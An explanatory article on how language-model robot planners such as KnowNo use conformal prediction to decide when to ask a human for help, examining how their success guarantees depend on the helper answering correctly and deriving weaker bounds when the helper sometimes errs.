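# What the success guarantees of robots that ask for help assume about the human helper

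## How does a robot that asks for help arrive at a guaranteed success rate?

Robots that take instructions in everyday language mostly rely on a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind today's chatbots, to turn a sentence into actions. These instructions are often ambiguous, and the model may choose a wrong reading with high confidence. One line of robotics research therefore lets the robot ask a person before it acts, and uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask. The method is attractive because a designer can choose a success rate, say 85%, and prove that the robot will complete at least that share of its tasks correctly, provided that certain assumptions hold. Some of these assumptions concern the robot and its data, and others concern the helper, the person the robot asks, who is often but not always the user who gave the instruction.

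*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for this work with KnowNo, a system developed at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. The paper's running example is a kitchen robot that hears "place the bowl in the microwave" when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The user means the plastic bowl, and microwaving the metal one could damage the microwave or start a fire.

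### From an instruction to scored options

KnowNo's planner works in two passes. In the first, the LLM receives a text with the objects in view, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four candidate next actions that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list. In the second pass, the LLM has to name the correct option with a single letter from A to E, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's confidence score.

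The quiz format lets the robot use the probability of a letter for each action rather than the probability of the whole sentence describing it, which depends heavily on the sentence's length. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on sentence probabilities, their simulated robot needed help in every task with a vague quantity ("a few blocks"), compared with 79% of those tasks when they used letter probabilities.

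In the bowl example, Ren and colleagues show a confidence of 0.44 for putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, 0.41 for the metal bowl in the microwave, 0.08 for the plastic bowl in the recycling bin and 0.03 for the metal bowl in the landfill bin. Nothing ensures that an action with a confidence of 0.44 is right 44% of the time, so collecting options until their confidences add up to more than 85% does not guarantee that the correct one is included 85% of the time. The KnowNo team tried this summing rule as a baseline, and it did not hit the target consistently. Conformal prediction does not require the confidences to be accurate probabilities, because it uses past cases to measure how low the confidence in the correct action tends to fall.

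### Setting the cut-off

These robots use a variant called split conformal prediction, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. "Split" means that the calibration examples are separate from the examples used to train the model. A robot designer who uses an off-the-shelf LLM only has to supply the calibration examples.

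The designer first collects scenarios, each consisting of an environment, an instruction and the goal the user has in mind. For each scenario, a person marks the correct action among the planner's options (assume for now that there is exactly one). These labelled scenarios form the calibration set. The KnowNo team used 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for tasks with a single decision.

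Each calibration scenario then gets a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the planner's confidence in the correct action. A high score means the planner had low confidence in the correct action. In one of KnowNo's scenarios, there is an apple and a dirty sponge, and the user says, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The correct action is to put the apple in the compost bin. The planner's confidence in that action is 0.56, so the score is 0.44.

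Next the designer sorts the scores from small to large and picks the one at position

k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where N is the number of calibration scenarios, ε is the share of errors that the designer will tolerate, and the brackets mean rounding up. With N = 400 and ε = 0.15 this gives 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, so k = 341. The 341st smallest score is the threshold, written q̂.

In a new scenario, nobody has marked the correct action. The robot computes the confidence of each option and keeps those with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂. These options form the prediction set.

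The guarantee comes from a ranking argument that does not involve language models. The new scenario has a score, although nobody can see it, just as the 400 old ones do. Suppose that the 401 scenarios are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same however they are reordered. Then, if there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 401. The prediction set contains the correct action exactly when the new score is no larger than q̂, which happens when it is among the 341 smallest of the 401. The chance of that is 341/401, or 85.04%, and ties can only raise it. Using the 340th score would have given a chance of 84.8%, just short of the target, which is why the formula contains N + 1 and not N.

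Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the correct action with probability at least 1 − ε. This probability is called coverage.

Exchangeability is a mild statistical condition. Independent draws from the same source satisfy it, as do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. But if a designer calibrates the robot in an office kitchen and then sends it to a family home, where the objects and habits of speech differ, the 85% success rate is no longer guaranteed.

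The argument assumes nothing about the planner. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even random noise in place of confidence scores would give valid sets, though they would be too large to be useful. KnowNo's results show the same trade-off on a smaller scale. With GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for, the system arrived at a correct plan in 87% of kitchen tasks, against a target of 85%. However, it had to ask for help in 86% of the tasks, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM-2L. The experimenters assumed that the help was correct when they calculated both models' plan success rates.

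### When the robot asks

In the bowl illustration, the cut-off 1 − q̂ is 0.21, which does not come from the 400-scenario calculation above. The two microwave options pass, at 0.44 and 0.41, while the two bin options fail, at 0.08 and 0.03. Because two options are left, the robot asks, "Which one, plastic or metal?"

The general rule is just as short. If the prediction set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

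The tolerated error share ε therefore controls how often the robot asks for help. A smaller ε moves the threshold to a later place in the sorted list, which lowers the cut-off and keeps more options in the prediction set. The confidences of the five options add up to 1, so at most one option can pass a cut-off above 0.5, while nearly all of them pass a cut-off near zero. The size of the calibration set also limits how small ε can usefully be. With 400 scenarios, any ε below 1/401 (about 0.25%) would require the 401st score in a list of 400, and the robot could then keep the guarantee only by including all five options.

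Conformal prediction also keeps the sets small. If the planner's confidences equal the true probabilities, no other scheme with the same coverage has a smaller average set. But smaller sets don't always mean fewer questions, because the robot asks one question whether the set holds two options or five. Ren and colleagues leave minimizing the number of questions to future work.

### What the percentage averages over

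Coverage of 85% is an average over scenarios, not a guarantee for any particular one. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme example for a 90% guarantee, in which nine in ten people belong to group A and the rest to group B, and the prediction sets always contain the right answer for A and never for B. The guarantee holds, but it is worthless to everyone in group B. A separate guarantee for each kind of input would be better, but no method can provide this in full generality without further assumptions.

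In one kitchen scenario from the KnowNo experiments, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer", and there were two drawers, top and middle. The robot's prediction set contained only the top drawer, so it did not ask for help. The user did mean the top drawer, but Ren and colleagues attributed the result to the language model's bias towards top drawers. Had the user meant the middle drawer, the robot would have had the same text and the same prediction set, and would have opened the wrong drawer without asking. Such errors fall within the tolerated 15%, and the guarantee does not prevent them from being concentrated on one type of instruction or one user.

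The figure of 341/401 is also an average over all the sets of 400 calibration scenarios that could have been drawn, whereas a robot in use keeps a single set. The true coverage varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution with parameters 341 and 60. This distribution has a mean of 0.850 and a standard deviation of about 0.018, so nearly half of all calibration sets give the robot a coverage slightly under 85%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the ordinary guarantee fixes only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a calibration set gives unusually low coverage.

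For this reason, KnowNo uses a stricter version based on a result in Vovk's *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). The designer picks a second small number, δ, for the risk of drawing a bad calibration set, then raises the threshold until coverage reaches the target for all but a share δ of the possible sets. With 400 scenarios, a target of 85% and δ = 0.01, the Beta formula gives the 357th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 341st. This raises average coverage to 89%, but it also makes the sets larger and the robot ask more questions. The designer can then say with 99% confidence that this particular robot's coverage is at least 85%.

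### Tasks with several steps

Most household jobs take more than one decision, and good coverage at each step does not guarantee good coverage of the whole job. If three steps each had 85% coverage and their errors were independent, all three sets would contain the right action only 61% of the time. In practice the errors are not independent, because what the robot does at one step changes what it faces at the next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample that confidence scores can be accurate at every step and still misstate the chance that the whole run succeeds.

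KnowNo treats the whole task as a single data point. For each calibration scenario, the designer follows the correct actions, notes the planner's confidence in the correct action at every step, and keeps only the lowest value. The scenario's score is one minus that value, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged. The robot then applies the cut-off at each step. This works because the lowest confidence in a task passes the cut-off exactly when the confidence at every step does, in which case every prediction set contains the correct action. The cut-off is lower as a result, since each scenario contributes its lowest confidence. In a table-top experiment with ε = 0.25, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to the likes and dislikes of a simulated user. The plan was right in 76% of 50 trials. The robot asked for help on 58% of steps (the help rate) and at least once in 92% of trials.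 Later systems have kept this procedure. *CoFineLLM* (2025), a method for fine-tuning such planners, also scores each mission by its worst step, and *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) computes the same kind of threshold for a vision-language model that checks a robot's intended actions.

### Coverage and task success

The mathematics so far concerns coverage, the probability that the correct action is on the robot's list of options. A buyer or regulator wants to know the success bound, the guaranteed minimum probability that the robot completes the task correctly. Ren and colleagues give both the same value. Their first proposition states that a robot that has coverage 1 − ε and follows the asking rule completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of its tasks.

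When the prediction set holds only the correct option, coverage and task success differ mainly when the robot fails to carry that option out. In the kitchen experiments, the plan was correct in 87% of tasks but the robot completed only 76%, because its movement routines worked only about 86% of the time. When the set holds two or more options, coverage ensures only that the correct one is among those the robot asks about. The task then succeeds "With human truthfully providing help", as the project page of *Robots That Ask For Help* puts it. The robot had to ask for help in two-thirds of the kitchen tasks.

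## Where does the proof rely on the human?

Ren and colleagues derive a success bound from coverage in Proposition 1, which applies to tasks with a single decision. The condition on the helper appears a few lines before the proposition, not in it. There they state that, after the robot asks, the person chooses the correct option if it is in the set and halts the robot if it is not.

The one-sentence proof of the completion rate assumes "accurate human help" and concludes that a task can go wrong only if the correct option is missing from the set. Conformal prediction has already limited how often that happens.

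### From coverage to completed tasks

A KnowNo robot can complete a task in two ways. It acts alone on a lone option that is correct, or it asks with the correct option on its list and gets that option back as the answer. If its movements always work, this means that

P(task completed) = P(set contains the correct option) − P(set contains the correct option, but the robot asks and does not get it back).

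Conformal prediction keeps the first term on the right at 1 − ε or more. The method relies entirely on accurate help to make the second term zero. The calibration set can't be used to estimate the second term, because it contains scenarios, labels and confidence scores but no record of a person answering a question. Increasing the set from 400 scenarios to 40,000 would make the estimate of the first term more precise but provide no information about the second.

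The KnowNo paper's discussion lists as a limitation that the human has to "faithfully provide help", and it suggests bringing human error into the framework as future work. The "primary limitation" it names is that the text given to the planner must describe the scene fully and the robot must be able to carry out the action it chooses. The abstract promises statistical guarantees on task completion and mentions neither limitation.

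### What the helper has to do

The phrase "accurate human help" bundles several duties, and different lines of the paper depend on them.

The helper's most obvious duty is to pick the correct option whenever it is in the set. The proof of Proposition 1 uses this directly, and the proof for longer tasks uses it at every step where the robot asks for help. The helper therefore has to know what the user wants. This is easy for the user but harder for anyone else, and Ren and colleagues allow "any other supervisor agent" to take the person's place. A remote operator looking after ten robots would fit their definition, even without having heard the instruction.

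When all four of the planner's own ideas are wrong, the correct option is the fifth, "an option not listed here". Under a footnote to the helper's rule, the person then supplies the missing action. This turns a multiple-choice question into an open one, and the helper has to name an action that the robot's movement software can perform. If the fifth option passes the cut-off, the set contains the correct label, so the scenario counts as covered even though the person has done the planning.

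The published algorithm has a small gap. The robot is supposed to execute the action in any set with one option, but if that option is "an option not listed here", there is no action to execute. Presumably the robot asks for help in that case too, so it needs an answer even though it counts as certain under the rule.

The helper also has to understand the question. The proof assumes that the person chooses from the prediction set, but another footnote explains that the software first turns the set into an ordinary question. For the food-sorting robot, the options "put peanut butter in blue plate" and "put peanut butter in green plate" become "Do you like peanut butter or not?" For the kitchen robot, a language model writes the question. The software then has to match the reply to an option. The proof doesn't account for a question that leaves out an option, or for a reply that the software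 matches to the wrong one. If the set in the bowl example had also contained "an option not listed here", the question "Which one, plastic or metal?" would have left it out, and a user who wanted a glass bowl from the cupboard would have had to object to the question instead of answering it.

Then the helper has to answer at all, and in time. The paper writes the helper as a mathematical function, and a function returns a value for every input. The algorithm for tasks with several steps has a single line for the case where the robot is unsure, "Ask for human help", after which it goes on to the next step. It sets no deadline and contains no branch for silence. Time in the model advances only when the robot acts, so a wait of two seconds and a wait of two hours look the same. (When a step has several acceptable options, the proof also needs the helper to take the one that the planner ranked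 highest.)

### Where the helper enters coverage itself

For a single decision, coverage requires only that the scenarios be exchangeable and that the designer leave the planner and its prompts unchanged. It doesn't depend on anyone answering the robot's questions, because all the duties described above apply after the robot has built its prediction set. If the helper never answered, the set would still contain the correct option 85% of the time, and only the share of completed tasks would fall.

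The proof works only if the helper picks the option that the new scenario would have been labelled with during calibration. The paper uses the symbol y_test for both the label in the coverage guarantee and the person's choice in the helper's rule. Ren and colleagues make the two the same by including the user's goal in the definition of a scenario, and they envision a robot that collects its calibration data at home, from an end user who reveals their true intentions. If somebody else writes the labels, the set will contain the labeller's choice at the promised rate, but it may contain the user's choice less often.

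In tasks with several steps, the helper's answers also affect which situations the robot meets later. Every calibration sequence is built on the assumption that the actions at all earlier steps were correct. The proof then considers three cases at a given step. If the prediction set contains only the correct option, the robot acts correctly by itself. If the set also contains other options, the robot acts correctly thanks to the helper. In the third case, the set lacks the correct option, and conformal prediction bounds the probability of this happening.

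As long as every action so far has been correct, the robot stays in situations like those in its calibration data. Suppose the sorting robot asks about the toy cheese and the helper gives the wrong answer. The cheese is now on the wrong plate, and the planner must choose the next step from an arrangement that appeared in no calibration sequence. The paper already counts this task as a failure, so further mistakes in it can't lower the success rate any more. But even if the robot could still repair the mistake, there is no guarantee that the repair will be among its options.

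### When the correct option is missing

With ε = 0.15, the prediction set may lack the correct option in up to 15% of scenarios. If the set holds two or more wrong options, the robot asks and a faithful helper stops it. If the set is empty because no option reached the cut-off, KnowNo's rule also has the robot ask, though it has no options to offer. If the set holds one wrong option, the robot carries it out without asking. This would have happened in the soda scenario if the user had meant the middle drawer.

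All of these count as failures under the proposition, so halting the robot does not raise the bound of 1 − ε, but it does change the consequences of the failure. Suppose the user means a glass bowl and the set holds only the plastic and the metal one. Halting the robot leaves the user with cold food, while answering "metal" because the robot offered it may start a fire. Each outcome counts as one failed task in the completion rate. A helper who replies "neither, the glass one" could rescue the task. KnowNo's written rule does not provide for that reply when the correct option is missing, so a robot that accepted it might complete more tasks than its coverage suggests.

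A success bound therefore does not specify how many of the permitted failures are halts rather than wrong actions. The KnowNo results do not separate the two either, so a reader cannot tell how many of the kitchen robot's failed plans (13% of all plans) a helper stopped.

The split matters more as planners learn to ask for help less often. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) describes a successor to KnowNo called RCIP. In one simulation, a robot shares a house with a simulated person and has to keep a safe distance. RCIP planned correctly in 86% of runs, and its per-run help rate was 0.00, so in practically all of the other 14% nobody had the chance to prevent the error. KnowNo's method planned correctly in 88% of runs in the same simulation, but it asked for help in 58% of runs.

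### What the experiments test

Ren and colleagues report target rates, plan success and help rates for three physical set-ups. The last column below is calculated from their figures. In the kitchen, for example, the robot planned correctly in 87 of every 100 tasks and acted without asking in 33, so at least 54 of the correct plans depended on a human's answer.

| Set-up | Target | Correct plans | Tasks with a question | Correct plans that depended on an answer, per 100 tasks |
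|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting three toy foods | 75% | 76% | 92% | at least 68 |
| Kitchen robot | 85% | 87% | 67% | at least 54 |
| Two-armed robot | 85% | 84% | 92% | at least 76 |

In ten trials on the physical two-armed robot, it asked for help nine times and succeeded nine times. The experimenters deliberately caused this high help rate by making every instruction ambiguous. For example, one instruction was to hand over a mango, with no mention of which side of the table the person was standing on, and each arm could reach only part of the table.

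The plan success rates are compatible with the targets. The two-armed robot falls one percentage point short, but even with 200 trials the standard error would be about 2.5 points. In the sorting test, 38 of 50 trials had a correct plan, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 86%. Fifty trials are therefore too few to show that the robot achieves its target "precisely", as the paper says.

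None of these figures tests the helper, because KnowNo assumes faithful help throughout. In the sorting task, a list of 28 toy foods, 14 liked and 14 disliked, stood in for the user, and the robot's instructions revealed ten of these preferences. In the kitchen, an instruction such as "Put the Coke in the drawer" did not specify which drawer, so the experimenters picked the intended one at random, and there was always a definite right answer. If the robot asked for help, its plan stayed correct exactly when its set of options included the right one. The column of correct plans therefore measures coverage. It supports the part of the argument that is already proved, but provides no evidence on whether people answer the way the proof requires.

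The help still made a large difference. When the robot always carried out its highest-scoring option and never asked, its plans were correct in 41% of the sorting trials and 62% of the kitchen tasks. The experiments assume that the help is perfect, so the gains from asking (35 and 25 percentage points) are what perfect answers would add.

With a faithful helper, even a useless planner can get a perfect score. In *CoFineLLM*, before fine-tuning, the small language model put all six available actions (turn left, turn right, go forward and so on) into the prediction set at every step, and asked for help every time. Its "coverage rate" was 100%, because the paper defines that rate as the share of missions with a correct plan when a user answers each question. A person answering those questions would be choosing the robot's every action. In an object-sorting experiment by Lidard and colleagues,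 a baseline that asked for help in every trial also had a plan success rate of 100%.

### What later planners state about the helper

Later conformal planners have changed what the helper does, but the guarantees of the three listed with KnowNo in this table don't account for the helper's errors.

| Paper | Year | What the helper does | What the main result bounds | Treatment of wrong, late or missing answers |
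|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 2023 | Picks the correct option, supplies an unlisted one, or halts the robot | Task completion | Names unfaithful help as a limitation; nothing on late or missing answers |
| Lidard and colleagues | 2024 | States their true intent | How often the set misses the best action, and how often the robot asks | Assumes that no wrong action follows a question; nothing on late or missing answers |
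| *CoFineLLM* | 2025 | Picks the correct action or halts the robot | Coverage of the whole plan, which the paper equates with a correct plan | None |
| *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* | 2026 | Answers in free text, or corrects the robot's movement by hand | Coverage of all correct options | None; the stated limitations concern the robot's predictions |

RCIP makes the largest change. Its robot predicts what the person intends and forms a set of the best actions for each plausible intent. In one experiment, a person has begun sorting objects into bins for vegetables, toys and orange things, and the robot has to place a carrot. The robot asks for help only if the plausible intents lead to different actions. The person then states the intent, and the robot carries out the best action for it, even if the set lacked that action. So by asking, the robot can complete a task that KnowNo's rule would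 halt. With faithful help, RCIP fails only when the best action is missing from the set and the set holds at most one action.

This makes a faithful helper more useful but requires more of the person. Lidard and colleagues assume that the intent comes from a finite list, that the person can put it into words, and that person and robot act in good faith. They leave non-cooperative people to future work. Their propositions bound how often the set misses the best action in a single decision, but make no claim about completed tasks. Lidard and colleagues can also bound how often the robot asks for help, which limits how often success depends on an answer. Tightening either bound makes the other harder to meet, and if a designer sets both too strictly, calibration finds no valid setting.

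*CoFineLLM* keeps KnowNo's helper unchanged and trains the planner to ask less often. The paper describes a person who selects the correct action if it is in the set, and states that the resulting plan is correct with probability at least 1 − α (its symbol for ε), with no further condition. After fine-tuning for a 95% target, the planner asked on 9.7% of steps, but only 49.8% of missions finished without a question, so about half still depended on at least one answer.

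In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a robot told to "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" asks the user which side that is. A vision-language model summarizes the reply, the summary replaces the original instruction, and the robot checks its options again, repeating this until only one is left. The coverage theorem applies to instructions drawn the same way as those in the calibration data, and its proof does not cover instructions that a model has rewritten from a user's reply. If the only option left is "none of the above", the robot asks the user to correct its movement through a hand controller, so the user also needs some skill at operating a robot arm.

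The paper claims that the theorem ensures success in a fraction 1 − ε of scenarios, "by either executing the correct action sample or selecting the correct resolution strategy". Under this definition, asking for the right kind of help already counts as a success. In the hardware experiment, a robot arm puts a cup into one of two bins, and the target success rate is 85%. With 20 ambiguous instructions, before any retraining, the robot completed 65% of the tasks, properly asked for help in 25% and chose an action that failed in 10%. Counting the proper requests as successes gives 90%, above the target, but the share of cups in the right bin is 20 points below it.

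## How much of the bound survives when the helper is sometimes wrong?

KnowNo's success bound holds only if the helper never picks a wrong option when the correct one is in the set. If the helper sometimes does, the probability of that error must be subtracted from the bound. The derivation below uses only Ren and colleagues' definitions and a few lines of arithmetic, though it does not come from a published paper.

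### One question per task

Take a task with a single decision. Its plan can now go wrong in two ways. Either the set misses the correct option, which has a probability of at most ε, or the set contains it, the robot asks, and the helper errs. Let h be the help rate, counted here as the share of tasks in which the robot asks. Let w be the helper error rate, the probability that the helper's answer is wrong although the correct option was in the set. The second kind of failure has a probability of at most w·h, so

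P(task completed) ≥ 1 − ε − w·h.

In KnowNo's kitchen experiment, the target success rate was 85% and the robot asked for help in 67% of tasks. If the helper answers one question in ten incorrectly, the lower bound on the success rate falls to 0.85 − 0.10 × 0.67 = 0.783, or about 78%.

The formula holds even if the helper's errors depend on the task or on the planner's confidence, because w is an average over the questions the robot asks. It is slightly pessimistic because h includes questions whose options lack the correct one, and ε already accounts for those tasks. If coverage in the kitchen is exactly 85%, such questions make up at most 15% of tasks, and the true loss at w = 0.10 is between 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points.

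For a robot that asks almost every time, a product gives a tighter bound than a difference. Wrong answers can spoil only tasks in which the set contains the correct option, so the success rate is at least (1 − ε)(1 − w). At w = 0.10, this gives a bound of 76.5% for the two-armed KnowNo robot, which asked in 92% of tasks, compared with 75.8% from the first formula.

*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) gives a similar product for people who classify images by choosing from a conformal prediction set. Its first lemma shows that the whole system's accuracy is at least 1 − α (the paper's α is ε here) times a probability that depends on the experts. For a single expert, this is the probability that the expert is more likely to be right than wrong about the image. That probability differs from the share of right answers, and it depends on a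 statistical model of how experts choose. The lemma has no help rate because the experts answer every time. A robot that acts alone on a third of its tasks needs the version with h.

### Several questions per task

In a longer task, the helper has several chances to make a mistake. The correction then uses the expected number of questions per task, Q, in place of h:

P(task completed) ≥ 1 − ε − w·Q.

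This bound holds even though a wrong answer takes the robot out of the calibrated situations, because the task has already failed by then and only the first mistake matters. If the first mistake comes from a set that misses the correct option, ε already accounts for it. The chance that it comes from a wrong answer is at most w times the expected number of questions on the error-free run.

Q therefore needs to include only questions asked on runs without mistakes. An experiment with a simulated helper that is always correct comes close to measuring this, so the published help rates are usable here even though no real person answered.

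KnowNo's food-sorting robot asked for help on 58% of steps. Ren and colleagues put three items on the table in each trial but do not state how many decisions the robot made. Three decisions would fit their results. If the robot had an independent 58% chance of asking at each of three steps, about 93% of trials would include a question, and they report 92%. With three steps per task, the robot would ask an average of 1.74 questions. A helper who answered only 5% of them wrongly would lower the bound from 75% to about 66%.

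The loss grows with the length of the task and with the number of robots. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the method to teams. Its main theorem guarantees a mission success rate of at least 1 − α if the robots ask a user for help whenever a prediction set still holds several options after a fixed number of attempts. The theorem assumes that the robots execute their plans without error, but it has no term for the user's errors. Suppose that each of five robots needs two answers per mission, the target is 85%, and the user answers wrongly 5% of the time (w = 0.05). The corrected bound is 0.85 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.35, or 35%. This is the worst case, in which the wrong answers fall in different missions. If the errors were independent of each other and of coverage, all ten answers would be right in about 60% of missions, and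 the team would complete about 51% of missions.

Helper errors also weaken guarantees about risks other than failure. For tasks with several steps, Lidard and colleagues limit such risks, for example the share of runs in which the robot asks a question, to α₂ + α₁. α₂ is the limit on calibrated runs, and α₁, the tolerated share of missed actions, allows for runs that leave the calibrated situations. They assume that the robot never takes a wrong action after asking. Wrong answers also lead the robot out of the calibrated situations, so the α₁ allowance has to grow by up to w·Q. The person may then get more questions than the designer promised.

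### A bound for any helper

If the designer knows nothing about the helper, w could be as high as 1. The bound then becomes 1 − ε − h, where h is the share of tasks with at least one question. Further questions in the same task don't change the bound, because one wrong answer is enough to ruin the task. For the kitchen robot, this gives 0.85 − 0.67 = 0.18. The robot acts alone in 33% of tasks, and in the worst case all the permitted errors are among them. For the sorting robot, the result is 0.75 − 0.92, which is below zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. Only 8% of the sorting trials passed without a question, which is less than the permitted error rate of 25%.

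The next table applies the formulas to help rates reported by Ren and colleagues. The helper error rates are invented.

| KnowNo set-up | Target | Questions per task | Bound at w = 5% | Bound at w = 10% | Bound at w = 20% | Bound for any helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated table, unusual names for objects | 85% | 0.18 | 84% | 83% | 81% | 67% |
| Kitchen | 85% | 0.67 | 82% | 78% | 72% | 18% |
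| Simulated table, vague quantities | 85% | 0.79 | 81% | 77% | 69% | 6% |
| Two-armed robot | 85% | 0.92 | 80% | 76% | 67% | none |
| Sorting three toy foods | 75% | 1.74 | 66% | 58% | 40% | none |

Four of these set-ups have the same target, but they depend on the helper to very different degrees. Changing the planner can also change this dependence while the target stays the same. When GPT-3.5 replaces PaLM-2L in the kitchen robot, the target stays at 85%, but the help rate rises from 67% to 86% and the success rate guaranteed with any helper falls from 18% to zero.

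The last column can also separate two methods with similar plan success. In a simulation by Lidard and colleagues, a robot car and a simulated human driver have to cross a room through five corridors, each one vehicle wide. RCIP planned correctly in 86% of runs and KnowNo in 87%, but RCIP asked for help in 27% of runs and KnowNo in 58%. At their common target of 85%, the bound for any helper is 58% for RCIP and 27% for KnowNo.

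If the helper is wrong often enough, the robot does better by never asking. In the kitchen, perfect help raised the success rate by 25 percentage points compared with never asking. A wrong answer would ruin a correct plan in between 54 and 67 of every 100 tasks, so that gain disappears once the helper answers somewhere between 37% and 46% of questions wrongly. In the sorting task, perfect help added 35 points, but the robot asked 1.74 questions per task, so the formula guarantees a benefit only while the error rate w is below about 20%.

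### When a higher target pays

A designer who worries about the success rate can ask for more coverage, but *CoFineLLM* notes that this enlarges the prediction sets and leads to more questions. With a perfect helper, the extra questions only take time, but a fallible helper could get any of them wrong.

Suppose that raising the kitchen robot's target from 85% to 95% would raise its help rate from 67% to 90% of tasks (the second pair of figures is invented). Coverage rises by 0.10 and the correction grows by 0.23w, so the change improves the bound only if w is below 0.10/0.23, or about 0.43. At w = 0.10, the bound rises from 78% to 86%. At w = 0.50, it falls slightly, from 51.5% to 50%.

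An error rate of 43% is very high for a choice between two bowls, so in single-decision tasks a higher target will usually raise the success bound. If the robot offers all five options every time, coverage is complete and the bound is 1 − w. With a helper who errs on 10% of questions, that is 90%, better than either setting above. The success bound alone therefore gives a designer little reason to let the robot act by itself. Better reasons are that it saves the helper's time and that people may answer less carefully when the robot asks more often, an effect that a fixed w leaves out.

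On longer tasks, the helper must be more reliable for a higher coverage target to help. If raising coverage by ten points increased the sorting robot's help rate from 58% to 90% of steps, the robot would ask 0.96 more questions per task. The higher target would then help only if w were below about 0.10.

### From measured rates to a guarantee

All these figures treat w and h as known. In practice a designer estimates both from samples, and the bound is a guarantee only if the designer uses upper confidence limits instead of the estimates. Suppose people answer 100 of the robot's questions and get 10 wrong. The estimate of w is then 10%, but its 95% upper limit is about 16%. If the help rate of 67% also comes from 100 tasks, its upper limit is about 75%. The bound is then 0.85 − 0.16 × 0.75 = 0.73, five points lower than with the plain estimates. Each upper limit has up to a 5% chance of being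 too low, and KnowNo's calibration has up to a 1% chance of failing, so the designer can claim the 73% with 89% confidence. Even after 30 correct answers in a row, the upper limit for w is 9.5%.

The help rate is easier to estimate than w. In tasks with one decision, the robot only has to compute its prediction sets for a few hundred new instructions, without any labels or answers from people. RCIP can also limit the help rate in advance. For single decisions, Lidard and colleagues prove that with probability 1 − δ their calibration keeps both the rate of missed actions below α₁ and the help rate below α₂. With α₁ = 0.15 and α₂ = 0.30, the corrected bound becomes 0.85 − 0.30w. That guarantee covers its coverage and help-rate parts, but w still has to be measured with people.

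The error rate w also has to be measured on the questions that the robot asks in use, because a test with easy questions will underestimate it if helpers' errors cluster on hard ones. If helpers err on 2% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of the kitchen robot's questions are easy, then w is 7.6%. With a help rate of 67% of tasks, the loss is 5.1 points. Now suppose a better planner resolves most of the easy cases by itself, so that the help rate falls to 30% but all the hard questions remain. The loss falls only to 4.4 points, because w nearly doubles to 14.5%. A designer who keeps using the old w would expect a loss of 2.3 points.

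The helper's error rate can also depend on which options the robot offers together. Paat and Shen start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often an expert gives each answer for each true label. For each prediction set, they keep only the entries for the options in that set and rescale them to add up to one. Suppose that, for waste that belongs in the compost, a user names the compost bin 70% of the time, the landfill bin 25% and the recycling bin 5%. In this model, the user is right 93% of the time when the robot offers compost or recycling, but only 74% of the time when it offers compost or landfill. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses past answers with known true labels to estimate which labels each expert tends to confuse. When the model's prediction set holds more than one label, the method chooses an expert based on the labels in the set. A robot with two possible helpers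 could lower w by choosing between them in this way, without asking for help less often.

The wording of the question also matters. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo assumes a correct answer to every question and so does not address how to make questions easy to answer. Any measured w therefore applies only to a particular way of asking, and a designer who rewrites the questions has to measure it again.

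### Putting a price on the question

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) builds the helper's errors into the decision to ask. Pathak and Krishna simulate a robot arm that has just failed at a task, for example because an object was heavier than expected. The robot can diagnose the cause itself and carry out the matching repair, or it can first ask a person one question. A script plays the person, naming the true cause 80% of the time, giving an unhelpful reply ("hard to say from here") 15% of the time, and naming a wrong cause 5% of the time. Pathak and Krishna made the answerer imperfect on purpose, because a perfect one would have biased the experiment in favor of asking.

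They measure costs in units of one retry. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question costs 3. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

After an unhelpful reply the robot falls back on its own diagnosis, so p appears in the second line too. The two expected costs are equal at p = 0.588, and below this value asking has the lower expected cost. A robot that is right 40% of the time expects a cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% it expects 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks, so it should act.

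The threshold falls from 0.82 when the penalty for asking a question is 1 to 0.24 when it is 6, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask. The threshold also depends on how often the helper is wrong. If the script named a wrong cause 25% of the time instead of 5%, and the true one only 60% of the time, the same formula would give a threshold of 0.35.

This rule minimizes the average cost for given values of p and the answer rates, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum share of correct repairs. When a question costs 10, the rule has a robot with a diagnostic accuracy of 32% act on its own, although about two in three of its repairs will be wrong. The inputs also lack the confidence limits that a guarantee needs. Pathak and Krishna estimate each model's accuracy from 25 episodes per type of failure, and they chose the answer rates rather than measuring them with people.

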